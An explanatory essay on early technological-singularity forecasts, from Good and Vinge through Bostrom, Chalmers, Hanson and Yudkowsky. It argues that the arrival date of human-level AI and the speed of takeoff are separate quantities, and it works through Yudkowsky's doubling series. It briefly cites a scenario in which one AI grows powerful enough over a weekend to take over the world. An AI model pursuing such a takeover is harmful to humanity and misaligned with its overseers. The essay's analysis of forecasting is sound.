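# How early singularity forecasts confused the speed of AI takeoff with its arrival date

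## How soon and how sudden are separate questions

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history when machines become more intelligent than people and the world begins to change faster than people can follow. The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument for it in 1965, which is that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity" caught on later, largely through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his 1993 essay, opens by predicting that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era will end "shortly after".

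Vinge's first sentence is about when the change will begin. The second is about how long it will take once it has begun, and he had a very short time in mind, perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)". A person can believe either sentence without the other. One person might expect human-level machines by 2020 and then decades of slow improvement, while another expects nothing for two centuries and then an upheaval within a week. But forecasters from the 1960s to the early 2000s often made both claims together.

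### A date that is a sum

Human-level AI here means AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, including AI research. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If human-level AI arrives in year T and takeoff lasts D years, superintelligence arrives in year T + D.

The forecast "superintelligence by 2010" limits the sum of two quantities, the date human-level AI arrives and the time it then takes to reach superintelligence. Someone who made the forecast in 2000, when no human-level AI existed, was committed to human-level AI by 2010 and a takeoff of at most ten years, but not to any particular split of the decade between the two. Human-level AI in 2001 followed by nine years of steady work would fit the forecast, as would human-level AI in December 2009 followed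 by a weekend of rapid progress. The forum LessWrong defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades, so the forecast alone doesn't show which kind the forecaster expected.

Some invented numbers show how much a single date can hide.

| Combination | T | D | Superintelligence at T + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and sudden | 2020 | 2 months | 2020 |
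| Soon and gradual | 2020 | 40 years | 2060 |
| Late and sudden | 2060 | 2 months | 2060 |
| Late and gradual | 2060 | 40 years | 2100 |

The two middle rows show the same year for superintelligence, but the people who held those views would disagree about nearly everything that happens before then.

People have held all four positions. Vinge's was soon and sudden. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was nearer to soon and gradual. He expected human-level AI in 2030, according to the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, and the Singularity, meaning a much wider transformation, in 2045. Late and sudden fits a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Bostrom thought it much harder to reach human-level AI than to get from there to superintelligence, so the first step might take quite a while and the second might be sudden. The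 economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, treated something like late and gradual as ordinary opinion, writing that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear eventually, given a billion years of trying. Vinge's claim was radical because it put the AI within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence (a slightly later milestone than T) between 2005 and 2030. A takeoff of a month or two makes little difference in a 300-month window, so believers in a hard takeoff seldom gave separate dates for the two events. Using one year for both is harmless among people who agree about D, but it misleads a reader who doesn't know that they agree.

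Hanson's message went to the Extropians list, a mailing list for followers of extropianism, a philosophy of open-ended human improvement through technology. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the April 1999 announcement of a new list, praised the Extropians' brilliance but passed on complaints that they said too little about what to do now and that none of them had the resources to do it. "Singularitarian" at first meant anyone who believed in a Singularity, but came to mean someone who thought it desirable and worked to bring it about. The most prominent singularitarian was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, who started SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), another list, for the most startling ideas about future technology. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians, with general AI as its big topic. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence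 Research Institute* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute, the singularitarians' own research organisation, to July of that year. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced topics preferred to the basics.

### Evidence about the date

Forecasters inferred the arrival date from the growth of computing power, estimates of the brain's processing power, and the state of research on AI and the brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) explains this reasoning more clearly than most forecasts.

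Bostrom estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He multiplied its 10¹¹ or so neurons by some 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals a second per synapse and perhaps 5 bits a signal, then rounded. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of Moravec's figure. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach that figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might then wait up to ten more years to get machines of that class. Bostrom relied on neuroscience for the software, and made "a wild guess" that enough would be known about the brain's basic principles by 2012.

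The hardware half of this held up well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. A computing trend can forecast when hardware will stop being an obstacle, but it gives the arrival date of AI only if no other obstacles remain.

Bostrom and Chalmers drew different conclusions from the history of AI research about whether anything else stood in the way. Bostrom blamed the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s on machines with roughly the power of an insect's brain, so he did not count the past failures as evidence against future success. Chalmers concluded from the long series of optimistic predictions and disappointments that the main bottleneck was software, which made hardware extrapolation a poor guide. The 2005 result favours Chalmers. Bostrom explained in 2008 that his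 essay had made a case for superintelligence by 2033, but that all things considered he gave that outcome a probability below one half.

Every number in this calculation could be right and D would still be unknown.

### Evidence about the speed

Bostrom's essay has a separate section on what follows human-level AI, which doesn't use the essay's calculations about the brain. The considerations there and in the wider literature are self-improvement, faster thought, copying and spare hardware. All of them assume that human-level AI already exists, so none depends on when it arrives.

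The argument from self-improvement is Good's. Chalmers rebuilt it as an induction in which, if each system can create one significantly more intelligent than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Intelligence would keep rising, but the total gain would level off at about 21%, far short of an explosion.

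Even if the thesis holds, the induction gives no timescale. Chalmers acknowledges this and gets "soon after" from an extra premise, that systems beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is a more recent attempt to supply a timescale. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow, and finds that the software probably outpaces the effort. In its model, this means that AI that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, on a fixed amount of computing power. The argument concerns only D and works equally well for any T.

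Vinge argues mainly from faster serial thought. Humans can solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run simulations in their heads, and machines would run the same simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors do, and raised two objections. Progress accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. The second objection is weaker, since those computers were not doing the research. But Hanson was right that Vinge needed to explain how much progress a given gain in speed would produce.

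Bostrom pointed out that an AI would think twice as fast each time its hardware doubled in speed, even if its software stayed the same. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold speed-up takes ten years. The ordinary hardware trend alone would therefore produce a soft takeoff, and a hard takeoff would require some other source of improvement.

One possible cause of a sudden takeoff is copying. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next must start from scratch, but once one AI has mastered a field, others can load what it has learned and immediately perform as well. Sandberg (2009) reviewed mathematical models of the singularity and concluded that extremely rapid growth would become likely if "mental capital" could be copied in this way.

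Spare hardware could also make a late takeoff sudden. If the right software arrives late, there may already be many computers able to run it, and the first human-level AI could spread over many times the computing power it needs. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, so he expected machines to become intelligent only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on takeoff in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the same possibility. In the discussion below it, one participant reasonably asked why, if more hardware is cheap and useful, the project would not have bought it before its AI reached human level.

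The arrival date and the length of the takeoff are separate quantities, but they can influence each other. Where software is the bottleneck, every year of delay adds to the stock of spare hardware, so a later arrival could mean a shorter takeoff. Forecasters also use Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to estimate both when machines will match the brain and how quickly a mind already running on them will accelerate. A writer who used it for both could easily mistake the two arguments for one.

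### Steep is not the same as broken

People often describe a fast takeoff as a jump, but speed and continuity are different properties. Bostrom's 2014 model makes the difference easy to see:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If superintelligence takes a hundred times human intelligence, a multiple that Chalmers offers as an example, getting there from human level takes between six and seven doublings. The takeoff then lasts less than a week if each doubling takes a day, and about 66 years if each takes ten years. Both growth curves are smooth, and they differ only in their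 time scale.

A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, if improvement came in abrupt steps fifteen years apart with no progress in between. Predicting only that progress will be continuous therefore leaves D unspecified.

### How later authors drew the line

Chalmers made the distinction most neatly. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will come before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, in each case unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He concludes that AI++ will come "before too long", a period made up of one "before long" and two "soon after"s. This is the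 same sum, T + D, with D divided into the time from AI to AI+ and the time from AI+ to AI++.

Chalmers's own expectations also clearly separated the arrival date from the speed of takeoff. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and gave it somewhat better than even odds before 2100. He thought "within years" was not unreasonable for the steps after it. His official spans are much wider, and Hanson's *When Is “Soon”?* contrasts their generality with the scenario that Yudkowsky favoured, in which one machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. "Within decades" covers both that weekend and thirty years of steady improvement, so it leaves the speed of takeoff almost entirely open.

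Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute, also put the two questions in separate parts of their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. One part covers progress from the present to human-level AI, which they claim has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100. Another covers progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. There they claim that if human-level AI is created, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow, but they give no date for it.

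Bostrom's 2014 book addresses D directly and sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* disputes his argument for this view. His categories do not match the older terms, "hard" and "soft". By LessWrong's definition, a three-month takeoff is hard and a five-year one is soft, but Bostrom would call both moderate.

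## Good and Vinge put a date beside the feedback argument

### Good's argument and Good's opinion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave his five-step argument about self-improvement in a few lines near the start and his forecast some 45 pages later, in the conclusions.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
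2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 follows from the definition and the remark about design. Step 4 also requires that somebody set the machine to work on design, and that each new machine find further improvements about as easily as the last one did. Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Chalmers later tried to fill this gap with his proportionality thesis.

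No step in Good's argument gives a year or a length of time. His only remark on pace describes gradual improvement, although "explosion" suggests great speed. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replies that the machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

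By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence, so his intelligence explosion begins where takeoff ends. He discussed progress from human level separately, in a reply to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This is the closest he came to a claim about the length of takeoff, but he estimated only the money required, which doesn't determine how long takeoff would last.

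Good introduced his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. In the same sentence he said it would be the last invention man need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". A reader who saw only that sentence could easily take the explosion as a reason for the date.

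Good had little basis for the date. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, and he expected the feats of people working closely with computers to attract large grants by then. But he also estimated that a simulated brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that backers would put up more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, which was a thousandth of one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world. That was several hundred times too little, and Good did not say how quickly he expected the price of a neuron to fall.

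The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts only mildly against Good's judgment, since someone who calls an event "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time. It doesn't count against the five steps at all, because they describe what would happen if somebody built such a machine.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge had better evidence for his date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI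 enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The two forecasts differ slightly, because thirty years from his talk in March 1993 is March 2023, more than seven years before the end of 2030.

Vinge's window depended heavily on how much computing the brain does, and experts' estimates of that differed enormously. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. That put it between 2002 and 2032, close to Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe,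 in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the first gap takes 15 years and closing the second takes 50.

Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, there might never be a Singularity, by which he meant the creation of superhuman intelligence and the runaway that follows. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. All these figures bear on the date, and none measures how quickly a superhuman machine would improve once it existed.

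### Vinge's runaway

Vinge based his claim about speed on his analogy with the human advantage over natural selection. Greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He wrote that change might come "in the blink of an eye" and mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who had thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" when he asked what would happen a month or two later.

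An analogy of this kind can make acceleration plausible without showing how fast it would be. Vinge gave no reason to assume that machines would make progress a thousand times faster rather than ten times faster. A century's worth of progress would take about five weeks at the first speed and ten years at the second.

Vinge also saw that speed alone might not be enough. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of life would give a dog any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better kind of mind. Faster hardware leads directly only to the weak kind. Those faster minds would still have to work out how to build the strong kind, and the hardware curve doesn't show how long that would take.

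Vinge's essay nevertheless mixes date and speed in several places. It opens with the thirty-year forecast and moves directly to what would happen "shortly after". Later in the essay, Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, "will likely happen in the next century", which combines a deadline with a claim that change will come much faster than expected. In the paragraph about the month or two after the event, he also referred to its date, wishing he were viewing it from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". In his list of routes to the event, which he offered as grounds for confidence that it would occur, he also commented on speed, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, then "beings more intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter".

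Vinge also joined Good's two statements with an ellipsis, quoting the argument from the start of Good's paper and then the forecast for the twentieth century. The ellipsis omits about 45 pages, including Good's warning that the conclusions were mostly opinion. Five years later, in a comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson cut the two passages to one sentence.

### The argument over the jump

That comment was part of an attempt to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that conversations about the singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to do so. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, and 13 did, but Good was not one of them. Vinge replied to the comments, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list.

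Max More, a philosopher and a founder of extropianism, had no doubt that human-level AI would come "at some point", but he doubted that drastically superintelligent thinkers would follow immediately. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet made themselves smarter, so there was little reason to expect a human-level machine to do much better. Even a very fast machine would have to run experiments and wait for the results. The improvement might take years, decades or even centuries. More's objection was only about speed, which he noted was unusual, since most people who heard Vinge's idea balked at human-level AI itself.

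Vinge had noticed the same thing, and used part of his reply to sketch how human-level AI might never arrive. He imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Thirty years of doubling every 18 months would make the hardware about a million times more powerful, but the software would gain only twenty equal steps. This scenario, which Vinge did not claim was true, concerns when human-level AI would arrive, if it ever does. He still thought the transition itself would be "superfast", though he hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

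Yudkowsky thought More's objection was the best anyone had raised. He answered it in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) with a model of a "seed AI", his term for an AI that starts below human level and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. In the model, an AI's intelligence depends on its computing power, which is fixed in the short run, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence. The AI takes off if each gain in intelligence produces another at least as large, but gets stuck at a bottleneck if the gains dwindle. A later message in the thread, *Re: AI big wins*, treats the gains as a series with a finite sum, where a small sum is a bottleneck and a large one is a breakthrough. Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time would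 be a bottleneck.

Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck below human level, when an AI can tune its parts but doesn't understand its own architecture. He cited EURISKO as a precedent. This program, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could improve its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new domains. In *Human AI to superhuman*, the extracts he posted to the list on 7 September, he predicted "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human intelligence and quickly pass it. He argued that a machine with a person's understanding would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He compared this to the chess champion Garry Kasparov being able to pause for a fraction of a second while a computer examined a million moves. On this view, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive almost together, so a forecast can give the same date for both.

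Yudkowsky also offered an argument for More's position: all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps any mind tends to get stuck there. He replied that human brains are wired by genes and development, and a limit on that process is a poor guide to a mind that can redesign itself. He still allowed that a seed AI might stay at human level for some years, ten at most, which would be a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition.

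The model even links an early arrival to a slow takeoff. If a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power, its builders may wait a long time for the hardware. But once the AI becomes as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1% of that power to match its old intelligence and can use the rest to become more intelligent. If it needs only a tenth of the brain's power, it might run much sooner, possibly on the Internet of 1998, but with no power to spare it could stall until the hardware had doubled two or three more times.

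Hanson replied the next day by asking where such estimates came from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Humanity has become vastly more capable over a hundred thousand years, and Hanson thought that record was discouraging for Yudkowsky's view. He argued that people make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as people get smarter. He also argued that the whole economy improves together, with no single member getting far ahead. Large, easy improvements are rare, in his view, and most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated machine would find a long run of large ones.

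Yudkowsky answered that nothing in nature enhances itself, so analogies were no help. His argument was basically "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He expected a seed AI to progress through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", much as AI research had produced a few big wins among many failures.

On 10 September Hanson pointed out that this last remark was itself an analogy. He argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, concluding that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of small pieces of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky replied the same day by summarizing five AI breakthroughs in one sentence each.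 He added that the essential idea of general relativity takes two sentences to state and years to understand, which is a fair answer to Hanson's one-page argument. He dismissed Lenat's lesson, saying that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

Hanson's stronger point was that the arrival of modern humans may have raised the rate of growth, but it did not multiply their numbers a hundredfold in a few years. History might therefore be a reason to expect faster growth after AI, but not "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that evolution had improved human intelligence but human intelligence had not improved evolution, whereas a seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Its rate of progress would therefore depend on its own level, y′ = P(y). He meant the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions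 that a real AI would not follow it. He then listed the stages he expected, and wrote "Begin guesses" immediately before the sudden rise to far above human level, which was the stage he and Hanson were arguing about.

Hanson drew on a long record, but only of minds that could not rewrite their own code, and Yudkowsky was reasoning about a design that nobody had built. They debated the question again at much greater length in 2008.

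Nearly all of this was about speed, and dates came up only in passing. Yudkowsky had published a dated forecast in a 1996 essay, but on 18 September he gave a conditional one. With as much computing power as the brain and a Manhattan Project to help, he thought he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. He based the five years on his confidence as a programmer, and the hour to a year on what he had read about nanotechnology and other ways to build very fast computers. But he wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time", because technology would have to improve people before people could improve the technology.

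Hanson's own date was much later. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) inferred from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half, or perhaps sooner with the right technology. He was disappointed with the September discussion. Vinge had reduced his concept to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress and that it would make further progress harder to understand. Hanson concluded that Vinge held separate opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but was unwilling to defend them.

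### The window since 2010

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that friends now asked him whether things were on schedule. He kept his window of 2005 to 2030 and still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophe. He thought the most striking evidence of progress in classical AI was that computer-run models and Bayesian methods had come to dominate the sciences. Hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's curve. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain and a hundredth of Bostrom's.

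But he described the speed differently. In 1993 he had compared the change to the rise of humankind among the animals. In 2010 he thought a closer match might be the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared over millions of years, about half a billion years ago. The coming era, he thought, could see as much variety "in decades". He also thought that people and their early enhancements could keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them. This does not strictly contradict a takeoff of a month or two, since new kinds of mind could keep multiplying for decades after a sudden start, but a reader of the 2010 talk alone would not expect so fast a takeoff.

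The thirty years in the essay's first sentence ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. The window still had four years left in December 2026.

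## Yudkowsky's doubling series and the year 2021

Vinge could describe the speed of takeoff only by analogy. In early 1996, Yudkowsky gave a figure for it in *Staring into the Singularity*, a web essay that had reached version 1.2.5 by May 2001. The essay opens with a short argument about how fast AIs would improve and gives the year 2021 almost immediately afterward. The argument and the year come from different calculations, but even careful readers have confused them.

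### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restated it twice, in lines that Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Speed doubles every two years "of work", because engineers have to do the work, and therefore every two "subjective years of work", meaning two years as the engineers experience them. The three versions are equivalent while the engineers are human, but not when the engineers are AIs running on the computers they design. Two years after such AIs reach human equivalence, they have doubled their own speed. They can then do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year and the one after that six months.

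The doublings go on forever, but the time they take has a finite sum:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

Yudkowsky called the end of the series the Singularity, which here means the moment when computing speed becomes infinite. After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster than people, and a day and a half remains. After twenty they are a million times faster, and two minutes remain. A four-year takeoff counts as soft, but in this one the first doubling takes two years and nearly all the growth happens in the last few weeks.

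Only the machines' speed grows in the series. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. Machines that think a million times faster than people, but no better, have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Chalmers adds that the two explosions would work well together. If each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

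### What was supposed to happen in 2021

Just after the series, Yudkowsky wrote that if readers take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". The matching numbers are the speeds of a computer and a brain, so 2021 is the year of human equivalence, when the series starts. The series ends four years later, in 2025. But the sentence about 2021 comes straight after the word "Singularity", and Chalmers took 2021 as the date of the singularity.

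Yudkowsky's own figures support the first reading. In *Nanotechnology*, a message from November 1996, he put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom also did, and current computers at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, which gives a date of late 2021. He expected computing power to go to infinity three years after computers matched human researchers, and he dated the Singularity to about 2025.

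The three years come from using eighteen months as the first doubling time instead of two years. Yudkowsky used both doubling times that month. In another message, which Hanson quoted, he wrote that computer power doubles every two years and goes to infinity four years after human equivalence. The essay's opening seems to mix the two. Its series starts with two years, but a two-year doubling time would move the November estimate of human equivalence from 2021 to 2030.

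In another passage of the essay, which Hanson quoted in September 1998, computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035" if progress continues at the old rate. The same series follows, with doublings after two years, then one year, then six months, and infinity six months after that. Human equivalence comes fourteen years later than in the opening, but the takeoff still lasts four years.

Both dates rest on the assumption that AI will be ready as soon as the hardware is. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, three years before the date in the November calculation, but there was still no human-level AI in 2021. By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer needed the hardware trend for his date. He thought a large project could succeed within ten years on a substantial fraction of the existing Internet, with no technical improvement outside his own field.

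### Changing one input at a time

Two formulas separate the arrival date from the speed of takeoff. In them, d is the doubling time and r is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. Yudkowsky set r at one half.

years until human equivalence = d × log₂(brain's speed / computer's speed)

length of takeoff = d / (1 − r)

Only the first formula includes the brain's speed, and only the second includes r. The table starts from the essay's date of 2021 and uses two-year doublings for every change.

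| Change | Human equivalence | Length of takeoff | End of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2021 | 4 years | 2025 |
| Brain needs 1,000 times more computing | 2041 | 4 years | 2045 |
| Each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last | 2021 | 20 years | 2041 |
| Each doubling takes as long as the last | 2021 | No end | Never |

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so it delays human equivalence by about twenty years. An error of that size is realistic. If Yudkowsky had used Moravec's lower figure for the brain in November 1996, he would have got human equivalence in about 2006, followed by the same takeoff.

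The value of r depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work, so researchers who are twice as fast finish it in half the time. If each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, r is 0.9. If it takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and each doubling takes two years. Hanson raised this problem in 1996, when he wrote that the outcome depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a recursive Moore's law could outrun any task, however it scaled. But making faster computers is itself a task, and if its difficulty grows fast enough, the series never reaches the infinity that his reply relies on.

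An infinite sum also exaggerates the difference between values of r. The sum is finite when r is 0.9 and infinite when r is 1, but the first ten doublings look fairly similar, taking about 13 years when r is 0.9 and 20 years when r is 1. Those ten doublings give a thousandfold speed-up, and superintelligence doesn't require infinite speed.

The doubling time d is the only input that appears in both formulas. If computing speed doubled every three years rather than every eighteen months, the November estimate of human equivalence would move from 2021 to 2046, and the takeoff would last six years instead of three.

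In August 2001 Charles Hixson, a mailing-list member, made the simpler mistake of starting the takeoff in a year with no human-level AI to carry it out. After rereading the essay, he assumed that computers had been doubling every eighteen months as of that March, halved the time for each further doubling, and found that the curve went vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that even as a metaphor it would start only with human-equivalent AI researchers. He added that the real takeoff would probably take a couple of weeks, not a couple of years, because the AI could also improve its software and take over more hardware. So by then, at least, he did not expect takeoff to last four years.

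Hixson accepted that it was a metaphor but argued that the feedback had already begun, since computers helped with nearly every phase of chip design. He also admitted that the result shocked him. He had expected something between 2005 and 2030 ever since reading Vinge.

### What the series leaves out

The AIs in the series do nothing but think. Chip designers also have to build equipment, run tests and wait for the results, a point More made about superintelligence in general. Suppose that a tenth of the first two years, about ten weeks, is spent on experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten. Thinking time still halves with each doubling, but every doubling also takes those ten weeks, so the total time is no longer finite and computing speed never becomes infinite. The delay has to be large, however, to make the takeoff slow. With ten weeks of experiments per doubling, the first ten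 doublings take 5.6 years, compared with four in the original series. If experiments take up half of the first two years, ten doublings take twelve years.

Physical limits far above human speed have even less effect on the timing. Chalmers notes that known physics rules out unlimited speed, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. If computers could never run more than a million times faster than people, the series would stop two minutes early. A low limit would matter much more. Eugene Leitl, another mailing-list member, argued in November 1996 that computing was already in "the saturation zone". Memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected chipmakers to reach the limits of photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, and then have to wait for nanotechnology. Such a stall could delay human equivalence and interrupt the doublings expected to follow it.

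Hanson objected in 1998 that the history of computing didn't show the feedback Yudkowsky described. If the doubling time depended on all of humanity's thinking, computers should have improved as the human population grew, but for most of history they did not improve at all. If it depended only on the effort put into computer hardware, the doubling time should have shortened as the field hired more people, and Hanson doubted that it had shortened in proportion. This is good evidence that adding researchers gives diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about the effect of speeding researchers up, because a thousand engineers working side by side can't do everything that one engineer could do with a thousand times as long to think.

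Three years before Hixson, Damien Sullivan pointed out that the loop was already running, because engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Hixson and saw no reason why the next step should be explosive instead of exponential. Sullivan was right that the ordinary doubling time already includes the help that computers give to engineers, but the engineers had not become faster. Yudkowsky illustrated this in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers receive sealed computers from ten years in the future. He did not expect the doubling time to fall to a tenth of its usual length, because the same people would still be doing the thinking. The history of chip design therefore cannot directly show what happens when the designers speed up along with their computers.

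In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that he had no justification for continuing the doublings forever, or for assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. But he thought the series was too slow, because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed, and he called it a "least-case argument".

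Hanson answered that the doubling series was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages. He added that it could serve as a lower bound on future growth only if Yudkowsky first answered the objections that it was too fast. Hanson was right about the lower bound, because reasons why growth might be faster do not answer the reasons why it might be slower. Yudkowsky refused to produce a graph of power, speed and intelligence because he thought it would be "a statistical lie". The refusal was honest, but it left him with no calculation for the speed he actually believed in.

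### Infinity, half-seriously

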